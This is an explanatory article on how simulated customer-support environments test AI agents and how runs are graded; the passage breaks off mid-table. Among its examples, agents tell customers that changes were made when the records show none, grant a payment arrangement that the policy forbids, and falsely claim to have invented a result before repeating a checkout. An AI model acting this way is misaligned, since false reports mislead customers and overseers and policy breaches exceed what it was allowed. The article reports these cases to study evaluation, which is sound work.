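# How simulated customer-support environments test AI agents, and what low pass rates show

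## What these tests are and where they came from

A simulated customer-support environment imitates a company's help desk so that researchers can test AI agents. It contains a database of invented customers and orders, functions for reading and changing those records, and a document of company rules. The agent receives a request, often from a second language model that plays the customer, and must handle it as an employee would. Afterwards a program, or sometimes another language model, compares the outcome with the task's requirements, and the run passes or fails.

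In this field, an agent is a language model that runs in a loop. It can call a function, read the result and act again until the conversation ends or it reaches a step limit. A system that can look up an order and issue a refund is an agent, but a chatbot that can only explain how refunds work is not.

Customer support has become a common setting for such tests, partly for commercial reasons. *The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities* (2026), an early paper on an environment called Corecraft, notes that companies could put agents into this work with little extra effort, and that requests range from simple lookups to problems that require reasoning across several systems. The results are also easier to check than those of most office work. For example, a tester can confirm a refund by looking at the order record.

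### A refund, step by step

Suppose a customer, Marta Lind, ordered a kettle and a desk lamp from an online shop. The kettle leaks, so she opens a chat to ask for her money back. In the test, a language model called the simulated user plays Marta. Its private instructions give her name, postcode and order, what she wants, and how she behaves. The agent cannot read those instructions, so it has to ask for the details.

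The agent has the company's policy, the written rules on what it may, must and must not do. The rules in this example follow those of tau-bench, an influential early test. The agent must first identify the customer by email address, or by name and postcode. It can accept a return only if the order's status is "delivered". The refund may go to the original payment method or to a gift card the customer already has. Before changing the database, the agent must list the details of the change and get an explicit yes from the customer.

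The agent asks for Marta's email address and then makes a tool call, which is a structured request to run one named function with particular values. This function finds a customer by email, so the value is Marta's address. The software runs it and returns a customer number. A second call fetches the order, which lists a kettle at $38, a lamp at $52, payment by Visa card, and the status "delivered". The policy therefore allows a return. The agent writes that it can take back the kettle and refund $38 to the Visa card, and asks whether to go ahead. It calls the function that files a return only after Marta agrees, filling in the order number, the kettle's item number, and the card.

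That last call changes the backend state, meaning the contents of the company's records at a given moment. The order is now marked "return requested" and lists one item, and it stays that way for the rest of the run. The earlier calls only read the records.

### Function-calling tests

Earlier tests concentrated on the tool call itself. *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)* (Patil, Mao and colleagues, 2025) describes the test that became the usual reference point. A model receives a request and the specifications of some functions, and has to produce the right call or, if none is appropriate, abstain. *LoopTool* (2025), a paper on training models to call tools, explains how a grader can check a call without running it. The grader parses the call into a syntax tree, which lays out the function name, argument names and values by structure, and compares the tree with a reference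 answer and the function's specification. For other items in the test, the grader executes the call and checks the result.

In Marta's case, the request in a test of this kind might be to return item 7 of order 1187 and refund the Visa card. A model gets full marks if it names the right function and fills in the three right values. Most of the work is already done, because the model doesn't have to find out who Marta is, which order she means, or whether the shop accepts the return.

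Patil and colleagues found that the leading models excel at single-turn calls, but that memory, decisions that depend on changing circumstances, and long chains of reasoning remain open problems.

A valid call is weak evidence that the work was done. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) lists several ways an agent can fail without making an invalid call. It may call the right function on the wrong record, for instance by returning the lamp. It may file the return before Marta has agreed to it. It may send her an acceptable message about her refund but leave the database unchanged. Or it may do what she asked and also do something she didn't ask for, such as cancelling another of her orders. Marta might not notice these failures, since a simulated customer typically sees only the agent's messages and not its tool calls.

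Errors of this sort turn up in real test runs. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (Banerjee, Lan and Cao, 2026) shows a run in which a $15.50 checkout went through twice. The agent's reply, its calls and the order of those calls all passed their checks. But the customer's loyalty balance was 310 points instead of 155, and only the comparison of the records caught the mistake.

Older and newer tests are not sharply divided. Malay, Nayak and colleagues (2026), in *EnterpriseOps-Gym*, write that general tool-use tests treat calls as "atomic and stateless", meaning that each call is separate and has no lasting effect. This description fits collections of single requests, but it fits the Berkeley leaderboard less well, because 1,000 of the 4,951 test items in its third version were multi-turn. For those items, the grader compares the state of the backend system after each turn.

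### tau-bench

Sierra, a company that sells AI agents for customer service, published tau-bench in June 2024. The name stands for tool, agent and user. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) drew on two mostly separate lines of research. Function-calling tests included tools, but the user supplied all the information in one opening instruction. Research on task-oriented dialogue (systems that book a table or a train by conversation) included exchanges over several turns, but it relied on conversations collected in advance, customers simulated with fixed rules, or paid human testers. In tau-bench, a language model, GPT-4, played the customer, and the agent had to talk with the customer, follow a policy and use a database in the same task.

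The tests covered two domains, retail and airline. The retail domain had 500 customers, 50 types of product, 1,000 orders and 115 tasks. The agent could cancel or modify pending orders, process returns and exchanges for delivered ones, and change addresses. The airline domain had 500 customers, 300 flights, 2,000 reservations and 50 tasks, which involved booking, changing, cancelling and refunding flights. The airline rules were more complex. For example, the number of free checked bags depended on both the passenger's membership tier and the cabin. The software did not enforce this rule, so the agent had to work out how many bags to charge for and enter the number itself.

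One retail task illustrates the difficulty. The simulated customer, Mei Davis, wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If she can do only one of these, she prefers whichever saves more money, and she wants to know the savings both ways. Her instructions also describe her as "in debt and sad today, but very brief". Under the policy, a delivered order can have one return or one exchange, not both. Returning the bottle saves $54.04 and the exchange saves $41.64, so the agent must process the return, make no other change to the database, and mention both sums to her.

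In the airline domain, the agent sometimes has to refuse a request. In one example, a customer asks to change a basic economy ticket, which the policy forbids. But the customer booked it less than 24 hours earlier, so the agent may cancel the ticket and offer to book a new one. The agent has to apply both rules to help the customer without breaking the policy.

Yao and colleagues kept grading simple by writing each customer's instructions so that the policy and the customer's wishes together allowed only one final state of the database. A run passed if the database ended in that state and the agent's messages contained any information the task required. The conversation could take any course, and the agent could look up any number of records within a limit of 30 actions. To find ambiguous tasks, they ran every retail task more than 40 times with GPT-4 Turbo and examined those it rarely or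 never passed. They acknowledged that an agent can still pass if it breaks the policy by filing the correct return without asking for confirmation.

The first results were low. GPT-4o, then OpenAI's leading model, passed 61.2% of runs in retail and 35.2% in airline. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus passed 44.2% and 34.7%, and the older GPT-3.5 Turbo passed 20.0% and 10.8%. The paper's headline claim that even the best agents succeed on fewer than half the tasks comes from GPT-4o's average of 48.2% over the two domains. That average weights the domains equally, but retail has more than twice as many tasks, so counting each task once would put GPT-4o at about 53%.

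In a second experiment, Yao and colleagues removed the policy from the agent's instructions and reran the tasks. GPT-4o's score fell by 22.4 percentage points on airline tasks but only 4.4 on retail tasks, where the rules are close to common sense. Most of its retail successes may therefore have depended little on the policy document.

A company that handles thousands of similar requests needs an agent that gets the same request right each time, so the tau-bench team also estimated the chance that an agent passes a task in all eight runs. For GPT-4o, this chance averaged under 25% across the retail tasks. Later work took up this result more often than the team's other results.

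These figures are now out of date. *J-tau* (Yano, Hirako and colleagues, 2026), a Japanese adaptation of the test, also reports results for recent models on the English tasks, which had been through corrections since 2024. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had pass rates of 84.5% in retail and 85.3% in airline.

### Later tests

In June 2025 Sierra followed with *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025), which added a telecom domain where the simulated customer also has tools, such as a switch for airplane mode, and the agent has to guide the customer in using them. Surge AI, which produces training data and tests for AI models, described Corecraft in early 2026. *EnterpriseBench Corecraft* (Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues, 2026) presents it as the support operation of a fictional online retailer of PC parts. ServiceNow Research built EnterpriseOps-Gym with the Montreal institute Mila and published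 it in March 2026. It has 1,150 tasks in eight areas of office work, including customer service. Microsoft's Thinkingbox-bench, from August 2026, has 507 tasks in retail, travel, car insurance and the internal help desks of a bank and a consulting firm. Salesforce published CRM-Agent-Bench in October 2026, with 555 tasks in nine domains of customer relationship management, the work of keeping track of a company's customers and its dealings with them.

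The best single-run results in the papers differ widely:

| Test | Best model in the paper | Pass rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| tau-bench (average of two domains) | GPT-4o | 48.2% | Yao and colleagues |
| τ²-bench (telecom) | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 49% | Barres and colleagues |
| Corecraft | Claude Opus 4.6 | 30.80% | Mehta and colleagues |
| EnterpriseOps-Gym | Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.4% | Malay and colleagues |
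| Thinkingbox-bench | Claude Opus 5 | 66.50% | Li and colleagues |
| CRM-Agent-Bench | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 83.60% | Banerjee and colleagues |

The tests differ in their tasks, the models tested and the rules for passing, so the table does not rank them by difficulty. Only Corecraft and EnterpriseOps-Gym have pass rates of about a third, and those results are for models available in early 2026. By December 2026, the best score on Artificial Analysis' *EnterpriseOps-Gym-AA Benchmark*, an independent implementation of the ServiceNow test, had reached 51.1%.

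Both teams drew firm conclusions from their low results. Mehta and colleagues write that Corecraft's tasks "expose genuine capability gaps" in the leading models, and Malay and colleagues write that current agents are not ready to work unsupervised in a company. But a run in these tests passes only if the agent meets every requirement. An agent that filed Marta's return correctly but sent the money to the wrong card would fail, just like one that never found her order. A run can also fail because of a fault in the task. If the best agents pass only a third of the tasks, what does that show about their abilities?

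## How the simulated company, its tools and its customers are built

The meaning of a low pass rate depends first on which records the agent could reach through its tools and whether it could question a customer. The main tests differ on both.

### What makes up a task

The environments in these tests are stateful, meaning that the agent's changes to the records last for the rest of the run. Li and colleagues define such an environment exactly in their paper on Thinkingbox, the software that runs Microsoft's test. They specify each task x by five parts:

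x = (b₀, g, T, U, C)

- b₀ is the backend state before the agent does anything. For Marta Lind's return, it would include her customer record and an order with the status "delivered".
- g is the user's goal, together with the facts the user can supply. Marta wants her money back for the kettle, and she knows her email address.
- T is the set of tools. Marta's task needs functions that find a customer, fetch an order and file a return.
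- U is the set of rules by which the simulated user replies.
- C is a set of checks that a program runs at the end. The agent never sees them. One of them might require that the order lists a return for the kettle and nothing else.

The company's policy has no letter of its own. The agent receives it at the start, along with the user's first message.

Li and colleagues write the full state of a run at step t as sₜ = (bₜ, zₜ, ℓₜ, qₜ), where bₜ is the company's current records, zₜ is what the simulated user knows and has heard so far, ℓₜ is a log of events that the checks may need, and qₜ indicates whether the run is still open. The agent sees none of these directly. It receives observations, which are messages from the user, tool results, or errors. It chooses each action based on the history of what it has observed and done, hₜ = (o₀, a₀, o₁, …, oₜ). An action is a message to the user, a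 tool call, or a decision to stop.

A problem of this form is called a partially observable Markov decision process. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the current state, the action and chance. "Partially observable" means that the agent cannot see the whole state.

The task resembles support work because the agent, like a human support worker, has only a partial view. If it could see Marta's order, her wishes and the required outcome in one place, the task would shrink to a single tool call. The partial view also means that an agent can fail by not looking something up. If it guesses the item number instead of fetching the order, the run fails just as it would if the agent had misunderstood the policy.

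### One run from start to finish

Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job* explains the stages of a run with the example of a hotel guest who wants a quiet room. At the start, the guest's booking lists no special requests, and a support ticket is open. At the end, the booking must list a request for a quiet room away from elevators and ice machines, and the ticket must be marked "solved" with the right resolution code.

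To load a task, the software combines the hotel company's base records with the records for that task and selects the tools the agent may use. It then opens a session by starting a new server process and filling it with the combined records. The server offers its tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard that lets agents find and call tools. In the travel domain, one server holds the booking, support, customer and payment tools, so a run needs only one process.

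The guest's opening message contains no booking reference, so the agent has to ask for it. The agent can then fetch the booking, see the empty list, and call the tool that modifies bookings. The server changes the record, and if the agent fetches the booking again, the new request appears in the list. Mistaken changes persist too. Mehta and colleagues built Corecraft to work the same way, so once the agent has processed a return, later searches in the same run show it.

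When a tool call fails, Thinkingbox passes the error to the agent without repairing anything. In one of the bank tasks, an employee with read-only access to an admin panel asks for permission to edit. The tool that grants access rejects the agent's call because the employee already has access to the panel. The agent has to find the alternative in the bank's policy, which requires it to treat a change of access level as a new access request.

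The agent ends the run by writing a closing marker or calling a tool for that purpose. The software then works out the side effects, meaning every lasting change the agent made to the records, whether intended or not. Li and colleagues write this as e = Δ(s₀, s_T, ρ), where s₀ and s_T are the first and last states, ρ is the record of the whole run, and Δ extracts the changes. In the quiet-room task, e should contain only the new entry on the booking and the update to the ticket. After the program has run its checks, the software shuts down the server and discards the session, even if the run failed.

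Three reserved tools start the session, report its side effects and close it. The agent never sees these tools. If it could call the one that starts the session, it could erase its mistakes and begin again.

### Why runs must not share records

If two runs of Marta's task used the same database, the first could affect the result of the second. Suppose the agent in the first run files the return, which changes the order's status to "return requested". The agent in the second run then correctly refuses the return because the order's status is no longer "delivered". The second run would still pass a check of the database, even though its agent changed nothing, because the required return is already recorded. If the first agent had returned the lamp by mistake, no later run could pass, however well the agent worked.

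Li and colleagues say that two attempts at a task must not share database rows or stored tool results. Otherwise, success rates over repeated runs and rewards in training would be unreliable.

Several of the tests use containers to achieve this separation. A container is an isolated software package that holds one copy of the environment, with its database, its tools and the programs they depend on. A tester can start a fresh copy in a known state and discard it afterwards. Other teams can run the same package on their own machines, which makes results easier to reproduce. Malay and colleagues start every EnterpriseOps-Gym run with a new database. *VAmoS Bench* (2026), a test of voice agents that handle simulated phone calls about customers' cards, gives each call its own container and database. When Mehta and colleagues trained a model on Corecraft, they gave each of its 16 attempts at a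 task a separate container, so the attempts could not interfere with each other by, for example, trying to refund the same order in a shared database.

Thinkingbox gets the same result by starting new server processes for each run, even when many runs happen at once. Each run needs a fresh copy, and a container is one convenient way to provide it.

### Corecraft

Surge AI distributes Corecraft as a bundle for Docker, a program for running containers. The bundle contains the tasks and their grading criteria, the company's records, the tool definitions, a server that executes the tool calls, and prompts that explain the agent's role and the company's policies.

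The records cover more than 2,500 individual entities, such as a customer or an order. Mehta and colleagues list 14 types: customers, orders, products, custom builds, support tickets, service agreements, shipments, compatibility rules, warranty policies, loyalty tiers, help articles, promotions, stock levels and company policies. Surge AI also counts workplace messages as a type in its announcement of the benchmark.

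The agent can call 23 tools through MCP. Some, such as `searchOrders` and `searchProducts`, search the records. Others, such as `processReturn` and `updateTicketStatus`, change them, and a few, such as `validateBuildCompatibility`, run diagnostic checks. Each tool has a schema that names its inputs. The customer search tool, for example, accepts a name, an email address, a loyalty tier (standard, gold or platinum) and a limit on the number of results, which defaults to 10.

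People with experience in customer support wrote the tasks. According to *The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities*, the designers began with the tasks they wanted, then added records and tools to support them. The simplest tasks need one search, such as counting the refunds in July 2025. In a harder task, a customer who ordered a processor and a motherboard is getting compatibility warnings. The agent must find the problem and suggest the cheapest fix, which requires looking up both parts, applying the compatibility rules, searching for replacements and comparing prices.

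The designers also made the data untidy on purpose. Some records are incomplete, some timestamps conflict, and some searches return only part of the answer without warning. In one task, a customer wants to know which of four motherboards is the most popular, judged by fulfilled orders over the last two months. The order search returns at most 10 results, and a search for each board returns exactly 10, so all four look equally popular. To get the true counts, the agent has to notice the suspicious number and search again with an earlier end date. For one board, three such searches returned 10, 10 and then 1.

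The tools and database have other, similar quirks. The tool that fetches an order may give the status "delivered" but no delivery date. The 21-day return window starts on that date, so the agent has to get it from the shipment search. The help-article search matches exact strings, so "cooling fan not starting" finds nothing, but "cooling" finds a relevant guide. The database spells one brand "VortexLabs", but a customer would naturally type "Vortex Labs".

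These traps are arguably fair, because the agent can get past each of them with the tools it has, and real company software has similar quirks. Some also come with a warning, such as the note in the help-article search's description that it matches substrings. But a human employee would learn these quirks in the first weeks of the job, whereas the agent encounters them afresh in every run. A failure on the motherboard task shows that the agent didn't question a suspiciously round result, but it is weaker evidence of how the agent would do if someone had told it about the limit.

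### Thinkingbox-bench and EnterpriseOps-Gym

Each of the five domains in Thinkingbox-bench has its own invented company. The simulated users at the bank and the consulting firm are employees who need help with accounts, equipment, training or expenses. Li and colleagues report the following figures:

| | Retail | Travel | Car insurance | Bank | Consulting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 98 | 104 | 100 | 104 | 101 |
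| Database tables | 22 | 17 | 14 | 20 | 30 |
| Database rows | 86 | 98 | 72 | 151 | 231 |
| Tools that change records | 16 | 10 | 14 | 13 | 13 |
| Tools that only read | 17 | 28 | 19 | 19 | 14 |
| Policy length (words) | 945 | 3,684 | 2,471 | 3,392 | 1,747 |
| Average actions per task | 4.4 | 8.8 | 4.7 | 6.7 | 5.8 |

The five databases are tiny, with 638 rows in total. But the policies are long and the records refer to one another, so most of the difficulty probably lies in applying the rules and making every update they require. In the travel domain, the agent has to follow nearly 3,700 words of rules, and a typical task takes about nine actions.

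The tasks are based on confidential cases from real support and operations work. Li and colleagues kept the structure of each case, such as which approval a request needs or which detail the customer leaves out, but replaced all the people, companies and records with invented ones. They ran the tasks, removed those with broken tools, ambiguous goals or outcomes that a program couldn't verify, and checked all the rest by hand. As in tau-bench, each task has exactly one correct final state, called the golden state, so the test excludes any case that a company could reasonably settle in more than one way. Li and colleagues do not claim that the tasks are a representative sample of office work.

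EnterpriseOps-Gym is much larger, with 164 database tables and 512 tools. Besides customer service, its tasks cover human resources, IT support, email, calendars, workplace chat and file storage, and some tasks combine several of these areas. The database for a task has 3,443 rows on average, and in customer service it can exceed 10,000. A task involves about 25 tables on average, and up to 73 when it combines areas.

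These tables depend on one another. In one customer-service task, the agent has to attach a help article to a case about Windows Server 2022 and email the customer a proposed solution. The case record doesn't include the customer's email address, so the agent has to use the contact number in it to find the contact record, which leads to the user account with the address. If the article came from an automated search, the policy requires the agent to label the link "suggested", even though the tool also accepts "applied" and "resolution".

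More than 160 people worked on the project through the data company Turing over about four months. For each task, they wrote a plan, carried it out by hand in the environment, and wrote database queries to check the result. Their solutions average about nine steps, and the longest has 34. They also made 30 of the tasks impossible, for instance by leaving out a necessary tool, to see whether agents would decline without changing anything. The 1,150 tasks cost about $100 each to create, or roughly $115,000 in total.

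The team ran draft tasks on GPT-5, Gemini and Claude models to find errors and to discard tasks that were too easy, with the stated aim of keeping only the most challenging ones. A pass rate of 37.4% on the remaining tasks therefore doesn't mean that the same agent would fail 63% of ordinary office requests.

In the main experiments, the agent received only the tools its task required, rather than all 512. This made the tasks easier because the agent didn't have to search for the right tools.

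### The simulated customer

A language model that plays a customer can spoil a test by giving away every detail in its first message, inventing an order number, or offering to do part of the agent's work. Li and colleagues tried to prevent all three problems in Thinkingbox-bench.

The customer's opening message is fixed text, so every agent begins with the same request. After that, GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model, writes the customer's replies. For each reply, it receives the conversation so far, the agent's latest message, and a private block of facts and rules. The block for one retail task contains the customer's name (Taylor Brooks), an email address, and the customer's goal, which is to upgrade to the shop's membership for free shipping and reward points. The model has no tools and no access to the agent's tool calls, the company's records or the hidden checks.

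Its standing instructions allow it to use only facts from the private block or the conversation, and it must copy names, numbers and dates exactly. It should answer only what the agent has just asked. If it knows some of the requested details, it gives those and asks about the rest. If it knows none of them, it replies "I don't know". When the agent asks it to draft a text or explain its reasoning, it must point out that this is the agent's job. Li and colleagues audited its replies and found that most stayed within the facts, though it did not always follow its instructions.

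The simulated user can reply at most ten times after the opening message, but this limit seldom matters. Li and colleagues sampled 15,000 conversations from runs of 15 models, and only 227 reached a tenth reply. In 5,843 of the 15,000, the simulated user never replied after the opening message. Some agents may have found everything they needed in the records, but an agent that asks nothing can't learn facts that only the user can provide.

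All this makes the simulated customer unusually easy to deal with, because it never misremembers a date, changes its mind or loses patience. Only the wording varies. The model playing the customer generates its words partly at random, so an agent that repeats a task may get slightly different replies.

Banerjee and colleagues use a similar customer in CRM-Agent-Bench, but their customer decides when to end the conversation, within a limit of 30 turns. The agent therefore can't close the conversation too soon, but the customer may leave before the agent has finished.

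Corecraft's benchmark runs had no back-and-forth conversation. Surge AI's announcement states that each leaderboard run was a single conversation turn, in which the agent could take up to 1,000 tool-calling steps, although Mehta and colleagues write that agents in Corecraft interact with simulated customers. *The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities* describes the same arrangement for the earlier tests, where the request arrives as one message and the run lasts until the agent gives its final answer. The message often comes from an employee who is helping a customer. EnterpriseOps-Gym also gives the agent a written request to carry out.

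The two tests with pass rates of about a third are also the two in which the agent has nobody to question. They do not measure how well it gets information from a customer. The agent also cannot clarify an unclear request, which a human worker could often do with one short message.

### Customers with tools of their own

In τ²-bench's telecom domain, both the agent and the simulated customer have tools. Barres and colleagues gave the domain two databases, one for the company and one for the customer's phone. The agent has 13 tools that act on the company's records, and the customer has 30 that act on the phone.

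Suppose the customer's mobile data doesn't work. The agent asks what the status bar shows. The simulated user calls a tool to read the phone's status, then reports the result. If airplane mode is on, the agent has to explain how to turn it off, and the simulated user does so with another tool call. The company's database and the phone's database also affect each other. For example, if the agent enables roaming on the company's side, the customer's phone can then roam.

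In Thinkingbox, the simulated user is part of the environment, because only the agent can change the records. In τ²-bench, the user has its own actions and observations, so the interaction is modelled as a *decentralised* partially observable Markov decision process. Success still depends on the agent, because the user should act only when the agent asks for something.

Barres and colleagues used a program to generate the telecom tasks. Each basic fault comes with a function that creates it (by turning on airplane mode, for instance), one or more that fix it, and one or more that test whether the fix worked. The program combined faults from 15 groups to produce 2,285 tasks, and the team selected 114 for the benchmark. The program also confirmed that each task had a working solution and that every part of that solution was necessary. Some of the simulated customers have a persona with little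 technical knowledge, which makes them harder to guide.

Giving the customer tools made the simulation more reliable, because the language model playing the customer could get answers from the phone's database instead of making them up. Barres and colleagues found that the simulated customer made errors in 16% of telecom conversations, compared with 40% in the retail domain of tau-bench. Critical errors occurred in 6% of the telecom conversations and 12% of the retail ones.

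The telecom tasks also have a version with no customer, in which the agent controls all the tools. Agents' pass rates fell by around 20% when they had to guide a user instead. The technical problem was the same in both versions, so much of the difficulty in this domain comes from communicating and coordinating with the user.

### Environments played by a language model

In all the environments described so far, ordinary code carries out the tool calls and a database stores the results. Building such a system for each new type of company takes a lot of work. *OccuBench* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoids most of that work by having a language model simulate the environment. This let it cover 100 kinds of professional task, including emergency triage, customs processing and authorising product returns.

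They describe the simulator with one equation:

(sₜ₊₁, oₜ₊₁) = f(sₜ, aₜ; c)

The agent takes action aₜ, usually a tool call, and the model f produces the next state and the result the agent sees. The configuration c contains the simulation rules, the tool definitions, the starting state and a description of what each part of the state means. After the start, the state exists only in the text of the interaction so far, not in a database, and the model has to infer the current state from that text at every step.

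Gemini 3 Flash was the standard simulator, but Hu and colleagues also ran eight agents with two other models in its place. The agents completed 67.9% of the tasks on average with Gemini 3 Flash and 63.4% with Qwen 3.5 Plus, but only 29.3% with GPT-5.2, even though GPT-5.2 was the best of the eight agents. Part of the drop may come from task selection, because the team had used only Gemini 3 Flash as the simulator when confirming that each task was solvable.

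Hu and colleagues give three examples in which, they argue, the simulator, GPT-5.2, caused a competent agent to fail. The clearest is the return of a damaged product with a lithium battery. The task's specification required the return to go through, but the simulator calculated from the dates that the 30-day return window had expired and rejected the return, so the agent could not have passed whatever it did.

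The other two examples are less clear-cut. In a hospital task, the simulator invented two empty rooms, and the agent put a patient in one of them. The agent was partly at fault, because its instructions said to use the room that another patient was leaving. In a helpdesk task, the simulator left a database specialist called Raj_NYC off a staff list, and the agent assigned the ticket to a manager instead. Hu and colleagues' printed traces show that the agent had asked for staff of tier 3 or above, and Raj_NYC is tier 2, so a correct database would have left him out too. They nevertheless treat the omission as a dropped record.

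A simulator of this kind makes it easy to add faults on purpose. In OccuBench, the average completion rate across nine leading models fell from 67.5% in a clean environment to 62.6% when some calls returned visible errors such as timeouts, and to 53.4% when some calls returned incomplete data without any warning. Corecraft's ten-result limit also leaves out data without warning, but it is harder to get around. An agent in OccuBench can recover the missing data by repeating the call, while in Corecraft it has to change the search.

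*Evaluating LLMs as Agentic Workflow Executors in Real-World Customer Support Skills* (2026) applies this idea to customer support, using a language model to imitate the company's tools in 500 scenarios. The model's prompt includes the current state of the records, and the model returns an updated state along with the result of each call. This should make records less likely to vanish between calls, although the model still decides what each update contains.

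## How a run is judged to have succeeded

When a run ends, a grader can examine the company's records, the agent's final message, and the sequence of tool calls. These can lead to different verdicts. In an example from Microsoft, an agent tells a hotel guest that it has added the request for a quiet room, but the booking's list of special requests is still empty, which the guest discovers at check-in.

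A grader that reads only the final message would pass this run, because nothing in the message looks wrong. The message is still the best evidence of some other mistakes, such as guaranteeing a quiet room when the hotel can only try to provide one.

The records show the empty list, whatever the agent said. But they don't show what the agent told the guest or, in Marta Lind's case, whether she had agreed to the return before the agent filed it.

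The sequence of calls, read alongside the conversation, would show whether Marta had agreed. It would also show that the hotel agent never changed the booking. But it is hard to decide which sequences to accept. A test could require the agent to fetch the booking, fetch the customer's profile, change the booking and update the ticket, in that order. Microsoft points out that a good agent might open the ticket first, skip the profile, or repeat a lookup after a temporary error. Such an agent would fail the test despite doing the job. In Thinkingbox, success therefore depends mainly on the records.

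### Comparing the records with a golden state

When the run ends, Thinkingbox computes a hash of the final records. A hash is a short string that works like a fingerprint: the same data always give the same string, and different data almost never do. The program compares it with the hash of the golden state, the final records that the task's authors specified as correct. If the two match, the records are correct. If they don't, the run fails, and the program reports which fields differ. Li and colleagues show what this turned up in several runs:

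- A field can have the wrong value. One customer's $745 stand mixer was 15 days late and stuck with the carrier. The agent opened a ticket about it and then marked the ticket "solved", but the golden state had the ticket on hold until the carrier resolved the problem.
- A record can be missing. In the bank task where the access tool rejects the agent's call, one agent ignored the error and told the employee that it had updated the access. The database had 12 access records instead of 13, and five tickets instead of six.
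- There can be an extra change. An insurance customer wanted more time to pay an overdue $210. The agent looked up her history, which showed two payment arrangements in the past year, the most her customer tier allowed. It granted a third anyway. Every tool call succeeded, but the golden state had no new arrangement.

Comparing the whole final database catches side effects that nobody foresaw, such as a duplicate ticket or a change to another guest's booking, because they make the hashes differ. EnterpriseOps-Gym instead runs database queries written for each task, so it can miss a side effect that no query checks for. According to Banerjee and colleagues, it also does not grade the agent's message.

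The comparison can't require every word to match, because agents describe the same work differently. In one quiet-room run that passed, GPT-5.4 wrote a long ticket description that no golden state could have contained word for word. It also entered the request as just "quiet room", while the expected entry in Microsoft's article includes "away from elevators and ice machines". The program must therefore ignore or standardise at least some free text.

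Some versions of Marta's case would not work with only one golden state. The policy allows a refund to her Visa card or to a gift card she already has. If she had no preference, both would be correct, but an agent that chose the gift card would fail if the golden state had the refund on the Visa card. Thinkingbox-bench leaves such cases out, so its pass rates are weak evidence of how well agents use discretion, which is part of a human support worker's job.

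In 477 of the 507 tasks, the verdict depends only on the records and side effects. An agent that made the right change could tell the guest that the hotel had refused the request and still pass. Li and colleagues accept this weakness because grading every message would make the results depend on a language model's judgement. Their pass rates could therefore be somewhat too high as a measure of customer service.

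### What simpler graders would miss

Li and colleagues reexamined 121,680 runs by 12 models to see how much the comparison of records adds. Of these runs, 79,853 had failed. The researchers checked how many of the failures a simpler grader would have marked as complete.

The simplest grader accepted any run whose final message contained the closing marker and no question. A stricter version also required at least one call to a tool that changes records. The strictest also required that the last tool result contain no explicit error.

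| What the failed runs had in common | Share of the 79,853 failures |
|---|---|
| Clean ending | 84.86% |
| Clean ending and a state-changing call | 80.88% |
| Both of these, and no error in the last tool result | 67.24% |
| Wrong value in a field | 77.61% |
| Unintended extra effect | 43.30% |
| Missing record or effect | 25.36% |

Most failed runs ended cleanly and included a state-changing call, so a grader that required only those two things would have wrongly passed 64,586 runs, or 53% of all runs in the comparison.

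A grader should look beyond the record the customer asked about, because in more than four out of ten failures the agent left something in the records that should not have been there. These extra effects may not have harmed a customer in every case, since a duplicate support ticket counts as much as an unauthorised refund. The categories also overlap, since one bad decision can produce both an extra record and a wrong value.

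Li and colleagues deliberately used weak graders for this comparison. None of the three checks whether the agent's message is accurate or answers the request, so the results don't show how well a careful reader would grade the runs. The researchers also started with runs that had failed the full set of checks, and they treated those verdicts as correct.

### Rubrics and LLM judges

Some requirements can't be checked from the records. In Microsoft's version of the hotel task, the agent must also tell the guest that the room preference is subject to availability. A language model reads the response and answers a yes-or-no question about it, because there are too many good ways to say this for a program to search for a fixed sentence.

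Some requirements are written as rubric criteria, and a model called an LLM judge decides whether a run meets them. Thinkingbox-bench uses rubric criteria in 30 tasks, split evenly between travel and the bank's help desk. One criterion, for example, forbids the agent from revealing a hotel's confidential classification. A run in these tasks must also pass the comparison of records.

Corecraft relies on rubrics much more heavily. Experts write several criteria for each task, covering such things as whether the answer is complete, correct and consistent with company policy. One criterion requires the response to identify that a power supply is too weak for a graphics card. When Mehta and colleagues trained a model on Corecraft, an LLM judge checked its final response against the criteria. The reward was the share of criteria met:

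r = (criteria met) / (criteria in the task)

A response that met three out of four criteria earned 0.75.

Corecraft's environment is stateful, but these training rewards depended on what the model wrote in its final response, not on a check of the environment's state. If the model claimed to have processed a return but never called the tool, a judge reading only that response would have no direct way to tell.

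The benchmark's pass rates also come from rubrics, and a run passes only if it meets every criterion. In presenting these results, Mehta and colleagues do not mention a golden state or say whether the judge sees the tool calls or records. The failures they describe there are wrong or incomplete answers and poor searches. In one, GPT-5.2 had to find all the November orders for a product but stopped at the ten most recent. In another, Claude Opus 4.6 added up the prices of a computer's parts without checking for a cheaper prebuilt model.

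For tasks like these, the agent's response is good evidence of success, because an agent is unlikely to list the right orders without having found them. A response saying that a return was processed is much weaker evidence that it was. If the benchmark's judge also reads only the response, the top score of 30.80% could include runs in which the agent described a change correctly but never made it.

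Mehta and colleagues argue that their judge is reliable because each criterion tests one concrete fact. Banerjee and colleagues had three people rate 108 decisions made by their own judge for CRM-Agent-Bench, with two people rating each decision. The two raters agreed on 96 decisions, and the judge matched them on 92 of these. In the other four, it failed replies that both people would have passed. The sample deliberately included extra failures, so these figures don't give the judge's accuracy on the whole benchmark.

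The raters and the judge saw only the instructions, the criteria and the agent's messages. Their agreement suggests that the judge assesses replies much as people do, but neither could check whether the agent had done what it said.

In one CRM-Agent-Bench run, the agent completed a $15.50 checkout, but the customer kept asking for timestamps and other details that the tools had not supplied. The agent then falsely said it had invented its earlier result, and later ran the whole checkout again. The judge found the required statement about loyalty points, reported no contradiction and still accepted the reply.

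### Checking the whole run

CRM-Agent-Bench combines all three kinds of evidence. Each task has what Banerjee and colleagues call a contract, a set of checks that the authors consider relevant to it. In one task, a customer wants to transfer $1,000 from an account that holds $180. The validation tool rejects the amount, and the customer says that she meant $50. The contract for this task uses five of the seven kinds of check below:

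| Check | Tasks that use it (of 555) | Requirement in the transfer task |
|---|---|---|
| Actions | 529 | Validate twice and transfer once |
| Arguments | 493 | Transfer $50 between the right accounts |
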